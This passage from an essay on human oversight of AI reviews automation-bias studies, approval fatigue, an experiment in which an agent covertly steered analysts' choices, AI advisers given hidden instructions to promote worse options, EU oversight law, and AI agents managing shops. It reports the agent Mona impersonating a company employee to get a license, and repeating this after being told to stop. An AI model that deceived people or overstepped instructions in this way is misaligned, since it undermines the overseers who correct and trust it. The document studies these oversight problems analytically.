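A reviewer has difficulty improving on a system that already makes few errors. Suppose the delivery AI proposes 1,000 route changes, 100 of them bad, and a supervisor catches 60 of the bad ones. If missing a bad change and rejecting a good one do equal harm, the review helps only if the supervisor rejects fewer than 60 of the 900 good changes. Now suppose a better AI makes only 10 bad proposals and the supervisor catches 6. Rejecting 6 of the 990 good changes would cancel the benefit. Review can still be worthwhile if a bad route could kill someone and rejecting a good one only wastes a few minutes.

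In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score were still less accurate than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and the scores affected their predictions differently for Black and white defendants. But participants had only a short written profile of each defendant, so they had almost no information that the algorithm lacked.

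Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Software gives them a risk score based on public records about the family. For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, reports that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

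The staff had heard the caller's account, which the software did not use, and they could look up the family's history themselves. If the score was low but the caller described a small child left alone overnight and the records contained three earlier reports, a staff member could see that the score didn't fit without knowing how the software worked. The staff limited the damage from a fault that nobody had warned them about, though they did not catch every error. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the software should have displayed, which was itself only an estimate.

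The best-known case of a person catching a machine's error also depended on knowledge from outside the system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the alarm.

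Research on a wider range of tasks suggests the same. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But when people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

### Errors that look right

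Reviewers do much worse when the only evidence they have is what the AI has already interpreted for them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

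| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them. Skill may not always help. According to The Transmitter, an earlier study of 50 professional mammogram readers found that the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used automated detection.

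A more recent experiment tested whether people notice that an AI is getting worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendations (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They told the physicians that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60 percent, then 50 percent, and finally zero in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another clue that something was wrong.

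Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half had to answer first and could then revise their answer. Researchers call this second approach "cognitive forcing". Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help because people who have already thought about a case should find it easier to disagree with the AI.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first ten recordings to 58 percent in the last ten. Only 12.5 percent of the physicians mentioned afterward that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the share rose to 37.5 percent.

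Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last ten recordings, physicians who did so gave the right final answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. With two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than chance. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the initial answers of those who answered first stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment. They had reached better answers by themselves, then abandoned some of them after seeing the AI's recommendation.

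Their mistake was more reasonable than it sounds, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time, the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is:

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

A sensible physician would defer to the AI. But if the AI is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.20, and the physician should nearly always keep their own judgment. The physicians needed to know the AI's current accuracy, and they could not learn it by thinking harder about one heart sound. Their confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

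From the second set of recordings onward, physicians using the AI were more accurate than the AI alone, so they must have rejected some of its bad recommendations. But they were less accurate than physicians working without it. In the first set, they did worse than the AI, which would have scored 90 percent on its own. By Dahl's test, physicians in this experiment had a large effect on the outcome, but a hospital would have done better using the AI alone for the first set and physicians alone after that.

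Eighteen of the 48 were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. All 48 judged recordings without a patient to examine, so they lacked the kind of additional information that helped the child-welfare staff. A real system might also fail more gradually, or only for some patients, which would be harder to notice.

Someone who looked at many cases together could have spotted the failure quickly. If the AI had been 96 percent accurate, the chance of five or more errors in ten recordings would have been about 1 in 46,000. A hospital that regularly tested the system on ten recordings with known diagnoses would have had strong evidence of the failure by the third set. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for monitoring, which Gaube and colleagues would call systemic oversight.

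### Choices with no wrong answer

An AI can also steer a decision without making an error that a reviewer could find. Many professional decisions have more than one defensible answer, and a person who trusts an AI's facts may also adopt its preferences.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study Anthropic published in October 2026, had 50 professional analysts work with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory program had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend whether to expand or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four decisions they faced along the way:

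- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield for each dollar of operating costs
- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the farms enrolled in the program
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent made an honest case for that option and could not falsify data. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

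The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had not influenced them. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative, so in Dahl's terms the agent's power over these choices was 0.72. When they explained their choices, 77 percent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

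KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77 percent of decisions. But analysts who already had a position switched in 60 percent of cases where the agent disagreed. As with the physicians, forming a view first gave limited protection.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. The four earlier choices may have mattered more. The researchers could predict 82 percent of the final recommendations from only the options the agent had favored in those choices, compared with 61 percent if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent. It still fits what political scientists found about agendas, since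 an analyst can freely make the last decision after someone else has shaped everything it depends on.

The analysts knew statistics but not farming, and Wright (2026) suggests in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that experienced farmers might have resisted more. An ordinary agent also has no secret instruction to take sides, but it may still favor some options. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If a thousand analysts use it, they may all reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement.

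Working with the agent also had benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The coin flips did not decide who used AI, so the two groups of analysts may have differed in other ways. But an employer could reasonably prefer the analyses done with AI, even though the agent had influenced most of the decisions in them.

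People also fail to notice when an adviser works against them. In September 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AIs had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that in financial decisions these AIs shifted preferences toward the worse options by up to 38 percentage points, yet between 79 and 87 percent of the people they advised still called them helpful. Satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way for the delivery firm to find out whether its AI was misleading the supervisors.

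### Approving an agent's work all day

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and it often asks its user for permission along the way. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also have to keep track of the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions, which pile up faster than anyone can read them.

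The problem grows with the number of agents, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation". If each agent asks for approval ten times an hour, a person supervising one agent has six minutes for each request, while a person supervising thirty has twelve seconds. The person supervising thirty may keep approving requests for weeks before a bad one gets through and someone notices that the checks have stopped working.

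Like Bainbridge, Mitchell and colleagues also expect reviewers to lose skills over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and 22 percent afterward. The doctors may have become less skilled, but the researchers did not assign clinics or patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

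Poor review can then make the AI worse. Developers often train agents on signals such as whether users approve their work. If tired users approve any work that has a confident, readable summary, training will reward the agent for writing such summaries. The approval rate would rise, and a manager who saw only that figure would think the agent had improved.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorize. They could concede more here, because much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' self-reports. It doesn't yet establish how quickly or how much people who oversee agents lose skills.

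Some people do keep checking AI output. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and they finished less as a result. Twenty people are too few for firm conclusions, but an employer who measured only output would penalize the people who reviewed best.

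Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies of six kinds and recommend combining them.

| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's |
| Decision design | The agent works freely within set limits and asks only about decisions that need human judgment |
| Behavioral monitoring | Managers plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them |
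| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving |

The first example did not help the physicians. It might work better in other tasks, or when the reviewer knows the system's current accuracy. Breaks and rotation help reviewers who are too tired to notice an error, but not those who have no way to detect it.

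Planted errors are more promising because they measure what reviewers catch. If the delivery firm plants 20 dangerous routes in a month's proposals and the supervisors stop 5, management knows that the approval step isn't working, even if the supervisors feel they are being careful. However, the test covers only errors that somebody thought to plant. It would not have revealed the influence on Anthropic's analysts, who approved nothing false. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance, which would make the test a form of surveillance.

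Decision design would change the supervisors' job most. If they reviewed 40 route changes in an eight-hour shift instead of 480, they would have twelve minutes for each and could phone a driver about the ice. But if the AI chooses the 40, it may leave out the changes it is wrongly confident about, so the firm would also need to pick some at random.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit, welfare and medicine. The delivery firm's AI could qualify too if it assigned routes on the basis of individual drivers' behavior. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can:

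- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition in a public place, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check would help less if both people made the same mistake because they were looking at the same blurry photograph. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

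The Act originally set these rules to take effect on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk uses and on August 2, 2027, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2, 2027, for the first group and August 2, 2028, for the second. On that timetable, companies do not yet have to comply in December 2026.

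Article 14 deals most directly with causal power and epistemic access. It does less for self-control, because awareness of automation bias doesn't give a reviewer more time or a way to check the answer. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study could disregard every recommendation, and they had an explanation of the system and figures on its accuracy. Those figures were out of date, so the duty to help people notice malfunctions may be the most important of Article 14's requirements. A developer could meet it by displaying how often the system has recently been right, instead of how it did in tests before its release.

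The EDPS sets a more demanding standard, though it says it is not interpreting the law. It calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. An organization can test this by comparing decisions made with and without the reviewer. The physicians would have failed on the first ten recordings, when the AI was working well and they made its results worse. They would have passed on the next ten because they were more accurate than the AI, though patients would have been better off if the hospital had switched the AI off.

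## Whether people directed by AI can refuse

Drivers could stop all of the delivery AI's routes at once by refusing to drive, while the supervisors who review its proposals can reject only one route at a time. According to the indispensability argument, people who carry out a system's instructions constrain it if they can refuse together without losing more than they can bear. Ride-hailing and food delivery provide the best test, because software has directed workers there for more than a decade. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the European Union now work through apps, and that algorithms hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them.

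### How an app makes refusing expensive

Ride-hailing and delivery apps direct people in four main ways, and each affects what workers lose by refusing and how easily they can find others who would refuse with them.

| What the software does | Cost of refusing | Effect on finding fellow workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Allocation:** offers a job to one driver, who has a few seconds to accept | The driver loses the fare, and frequent refusals can mean losing bonuses or better jobs | Drivers have no shared workplace and can't see who else got the offer |
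| **Pricing:** raises pay where drivers are scarce | A driver who logs off gives up the higher pay | Drivers see different offers, so they may not know they have the same complaint |
| **Ratings:** averages the scores that customers give | A customer can punish a refusal with one star | Drivers blame separate customers instead of one manager |
| **Deactivation:** closes an account, sometimes without warning | The driver loses all income from the app at once | People who organize others have the most to fear |

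Automatic pricing makes striking especially difficult. Suppose 100 drivers in a city each earn $25 an hour, and 40 log off in protest. The app raises pay to $35, which draws in 25 drivers who had planned to stay home. Each striker loses $25 an hour, each working driver earns $10 more than usual, and passengers still have 85 drivers. The app raises pay whenever drivers are scarce, so nobody at the company has to decide to break the strike.

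Ratings make small refusals risky too. Suppose an app closes accounts that average below 4.6 stars. A driver with 90 five-star ratings and 10 one-star ratings averages exactly 4.6, and can't safely refuse to carry a heavy suitcase or to wait ten minutes for a late passenger, even though no manager has ordered either.

Workers directed by software still have some contact with each other. Couriers wait outside the same restaurants, drivers wait in the same airport parking lots, and both use group chats. In a 2020 study of couriers in Britain and Italy, Arianna Tassinari and Vincenzo Maccarrone found that such meeting places helped couriers develop solidarity and organize protests.

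### Games that secure effort

Apps also give people many small decisions, such as where to wait and which jobs to take. The sociologist Michael Burawoy described a similar arrangement in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), based on his ten months as a machine operator in an engine factory near Chicago. He set out to explain why people there worked as hard as they did when their boss could not force them to.

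The factory guaranteed a minimum wage and paid a bonus for output above a quota. Operators turned earning the bonus into a game they called "making out". They looked for jobs with easy quotas, found quicker ways to set up their machines, and saved finished pieces for a bad day. They usually reported no more than 140 percent of the quota because they feared management would raise the quota if they reported more.

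Burawoy got caught up in the game himself. It made a dull shift pass faster and gave operators a reputation to protect. It also turned their frustration on coworkers, since an operator who waited half an hour for parts lost money and blamed the worker who brought them. Burawoy argued that people can't play a game and question its rules at the same time. By Dahl's test, the operators had power over how they reached the quota but hardly any over who set it or who kept the profit.

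Lindsey Cameron, who studied ride-hailing drivers and drove for an app herself, found two such games. In one, drivers tried to please passengers and earn high ratings. In the other, they kept conversation to a minimum and tried to earn as much as possible for their time. In a longer study published in 2024, she argued that frequent but narrow choices made drivers feel skillful and in control, even when they used those choices to get around the app's instructions. Drivers who get around the app by ignoring a bad offer still continue to drive for it.

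Other studies find limits to the comparison. Krishnan Vasudevan and Ngai Keung Chan (2022) reported that some Uber drivers went along with the company's bonuses and targets while others played against them. Ya-Wen Lei (2021) compared Chinese couriers who worked fixed shifts under local managers with couriers who logged in when they liked. Those who logged in when they liked were more inclined to protest, although they had more small choices and Burawoy's argument might therefore predict more consent. They had no local manager to settle complaints, and the platform could change their pay abruptly.

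Burawoy's account may explain this. He thought a game stopped absorbing people if the result became too uncertain, and his fellow operators had a union and a guaranteed wage. Many app workers have neither, and the company can change the rules overnight. If the delivery firm wanted its drivers to enjoy beating the AI's estimated times, it would do better not to change the estimates.

### What drivers have won by refusing

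Drivers and couriers have refused together many times. These four cases differ in how long people stopped work and what they had to live on while they did.

| Refusal | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| London, August 2016: Deliveroo couriers struck for about a week against a trial of pay per delivery instead of per hour | Deliveroo let couriers in the trial keep their hourly pay | Deliveroo moved to pay per delivery over the next few years |
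| Washington, 2019: drivers at Reagan National Airport switched off their apps together just before flights landed | The software registered a shortage and raised fares | A few minutes each time |
| Many cities, May 8, 2019: Uber drivers logged off for between two hours and a day | Uber sold its shares to the public two days later and made no general change to pay | No lasting gain |
| Oslo, 2019: Foodora couriers struck for five weeks | Foodora signed a collective agreement with higher pay and allowances for equipment | The agreement outlasted the strike and gave the union a basis for later negotiations |

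The Washington drivers used the pricing software to get a better fare. They could do this because they were waiting in one place and each lost only a few minutes' work. But they gained no say in how the app set fares. Uber had already said, in response to reports of similar tactics elsewhere, that it prohibited them and had technical safeguards.

The Oslo couriers were employees with a legal right to strike, and they belonged to a large union that could support them. They had what the third view calls an independent base, and they won the most durable change of the four. London's couriers had no employment contracts and depended on donations. Norway's strong unions could also have made Foodora more willing to settle, so legal status may not fully explain the different outcomes.

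Some couriers have refused orders individually while following a shared rule. Members of an American online group called DeclineNow agreed to reject DoorDash orders worth less than $7, expecting the company to raise its offer if nobody accepted. They lose less income than they would in a strike because they keep working. The tactic depends on enough other couriers doing the same, since anyone nearby can take a rejected order.

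Courts have sometimes reduced the penalties for refusing. In December 2020 a court in Bologna examined how Deliveroo ranked Italian couriers, who could book the best shifts only if their reliability scores were high. Couriers lost points if they missed a booked shift without canceling at least 24 hours ahead, even if they were ill or on strike. The court found this discriminatory and awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had stopped using the system the month before, so the ruling mattered more as a warning to other companies.

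In Britain, the penalties for refusing trips helped Uber drivers win legal rights. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2021 that the drivers were "workers" entitled to a minimum wage and paid holidays. One of its reasons was that Uber monitored how often drivers declined trips and temporarily logged out those who declined too many. Uber began paying at least the minimum wage the next month, but only from the moment a driver accepted a trip. The court had also counted the time drivers spent waiting for trips as work.

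Challenging a dismissal took longer and achieved less. Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its international headquarters, after it closed their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the appeals court found that in several cases the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions. In October a lower court imposed a penalty of €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied. The right to an explanation could help the drivers contest the decisions but did not restore their lost income.

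### Working for an AI manager

In 2026, AI agents began to manage people outside such apps. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how agents run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a gift shop there and another called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, says the businesses have no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). The agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose the staff, but Andon Labs kept several important decisions for itself.

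Andon Labs started the process that led to the shop's first dismissal and made the final decision, although an earlier post under Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, had claimed that Luna could "technically" fire people. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

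The staff refused some instructions without much trouble. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and when the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven. They pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account that the baristas then set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's strangest purchases to customers. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, also persuaded Mona to stop having sandwiches made in advance because they spoiled. When he asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona bought a cheaper cold plate.

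The baristas had power over the sandwiches by Dahl's test, but none over who managed them. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Andon Labs, the shop's owner, replaced the Google model behind Mona with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare the two. Grzelczak had found the first version flexible, but the new one was stricter. It checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns.

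Mona did not always follow instructions, even from its owner, Andon Labs. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol license, and did it again after the company told it to stop. The company could still have switched Mona off or taken away its email account, so it could more reliably stop Mona than instruct it.

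Refusing had few consequences at both businesses partly because the managers were lax. Luna approved every request for time off, and the shop lost about $62,000, according to NBC Palm Springs' *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (2026). In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), an employee called the job the easiest he had ever had. Few ordinary owners would accept such losses. A better model might also apply its attendance policy without a reminder. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December Luna was running on the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2.

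The other reason was that the shop's owner, Andon Labs, employed the staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so they could argue with the agent without their livelihoods depending on its reaction alone. But the company that provided this protection expects it to end. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone "for now", and that such guarantees will become impossible to maintain.

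People hired through RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can post tasks for humans, don't get an employment contract with the agent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that no legal system recognizes an agent as a person who could employ them. The journalist Reece Rogers accepted a $110 task to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but stopped answering when he discovered that it was an advertising stunt. Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* describes how the agent sent him ten follow-up messages, sometimes only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email address. Rogers had a job at *Wired* and could ignore the messages, but someone who needed the $110 might have delivered the flowers.

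In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks posted by the end of May, nearly all on RentAHuman. About 31 percent asked workers to prove their identity, and 19 percent required repeated work, availability or evidence. Only 72 tasks came from accounts labeled as agents or bots, so people probably did most of the hiring. By RentAHuman's count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, about a thousand for each task in the sample. Many may never have looked for work there, but a worker who objected to sending identification would have been easy to replace.

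### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024 to give people who work through apps more protection. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve. This one tells them to presume that people are employees if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. It also regulates the software:

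- **Human decisions.** A person, not software, must decide to suspend or close an account or do anything equally harmful to a worker.
- **Reasons and review.** The platform must explain such a decision in writing, no later than the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.
- **Oversight.** The people who oversee the software need the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate the software's effects with workers' representatives.
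- **Consultation.** The platform must inform and consult employees' representatives before it introduces or substantially changes automated management. They can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay.
- **Organizing.** The platform must give workers a private way to contact each other. It may not use personal data to predict whether they will join a union or strike.

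The last rule does most to help people refuse together, because it lets a courier find out who else got a pay cut. The rule on human decisions could easily lead to the kind of symbolic reviews that the Amsterdam court found at Uber. Protecting reviewers who override the software makes this less likely but doesn't give them more time for each case.

Consultation doesn't give workers a veto. After consulting the representatives and their expert, a platform can still introduce a new pay formula they oppose. A German works council, by contrast, can block some kinds of monitoring until the employer reaches an agreement. The consultation rules cover only employees, so self-employed couriers have a weaker collective voice, even though they can ask for a human review.

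EU member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Unions warned that some of the other countries planned to weaken existing protections. Germany, the only country to abstain when governments approved the directive, had not published a draft law by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound, 2026). Poland's draft was still new in early November, according to *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (Kowalik, 2026).

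In the other 23 countries, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until it is put into national law. Older rights, such as those the Uber drivers used in Amsterdam, still apply. The directive probably doesn't cover Mona's baristas, because a café that sells coffee over the counter isn't a digital labor platform. As more ordinary employers use AI to manage people, a law that covers only these platforms will leave many of those people out.

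### When somebody or something else can do the work

Apps made workers easier to replace long before AI could do their jobs. Suppose a city needs 600 drivers at any one time and 2,000 people have the app. Up to 1,400 can refuse to work before passengers notice a shortage, so a strike needs more than 70 percent of the drivers to join. Adding self-driving cars would raise that share, as it did at the delivery firm.

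Anyone who refuses an instruction in an occupation exposed to AI now has to consider whether the employer will need a replacement at all. Self-driving cars already make this a concern for drivers in some American cities. By April 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. AI also began affecting computer work soon after ChatGPT appeared. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in the most exposed occupations on the online marketplace Upwork got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to other work. Higher interest rates and other economic changes may explain part of such differences, but AI has also become much more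 capable since.

Physical work is different for now because AI systems still need people to do it. Andon Labs explained that Luna hired people because general-purpose robots were not yet good enough to run a shop. But this need does not protect any individual worker. About 30 people, some with doctorates, applied for Grzelczak's job in Stockholm. Mona needed a barista to serve coffee, but it could probably have replaced Grzelczak within days.

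Workers who are still hard to replace can sometimes slow automation. In October 2024, tens of thousands of dockworkers shut ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a 62 percent raise over six years and, after further talks, a contract that restricted automation and tied some new equipment to additional jobs. They had a strong union, and ships could not easily unload elsewhere. Like the Chilean truck owners in 1972, they stopped work while others still depended on it. The contract runs until 2030. By then, the employers may have better machines and more reason to wait out a strike.

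### Stopping a system and doing without it

People may have the right to stop a system but be unable to manage without it. An app driver can log off at any time but still has to pay rent. An organization can be in the same position, as the delivery firm is once it has laid off its dispatchers.

The San Francisco gift shop had this problem on a small scale. In June 2026, two members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs there while Luna was offline. An employee was present but could not take cash, a card or an electronic payment, because nobody had authorized it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails. The employee knew how to sell a mug, so the shop could have prepared for this at little cost with a cash box and written permission to use it.

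Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing many of a society's decisions to AI does not by itself leave people powerless, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Losing one can make the others much less useful. For example, a parliament could keep its legal authority over an AI that runs the power grid but never dare to use that authority because no engineers remember how to run the grid by hand.

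Austin, Texas, once had both the right to refuse ride-hailing apps that did not meet its conditions and a way to manage without them. In May 2016, its voters kept a rule that ride-hailing drivers must pass fingerprint checks, and Uber and Lyft shut down their services in the city two days later. Passengers and drivers had a difficult few weeks, but smaller companies and a new nonprofit, RideAustin, soon replaced much of the service. A year later, the Texas legislature overrode the city's rule with a statewide law that did not require fingerprints. The city could no longer insist on its conditions, and Uber and Lyft returned.
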